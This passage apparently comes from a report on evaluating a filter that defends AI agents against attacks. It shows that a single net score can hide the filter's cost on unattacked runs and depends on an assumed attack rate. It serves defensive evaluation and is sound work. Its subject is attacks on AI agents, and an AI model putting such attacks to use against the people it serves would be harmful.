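
A single figure that also included the benefit under attack would hide even more. In these results, the filter raises the share of solved tasks by ten points in attacked runs and lowers it by 3.1 in clean ones, so it raises the overall share only if more than about 24% of runs are attacked. If 1% of runs are attacked, the overall share falls by about three points. The filter may still be worth having, because an attack can do far more harm than a failed task. But a developer who publishes only a net gain of about 3.5 points has assumed that half of all runs are attacked, and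 readers who face fewer attacks cannot correct the figure.
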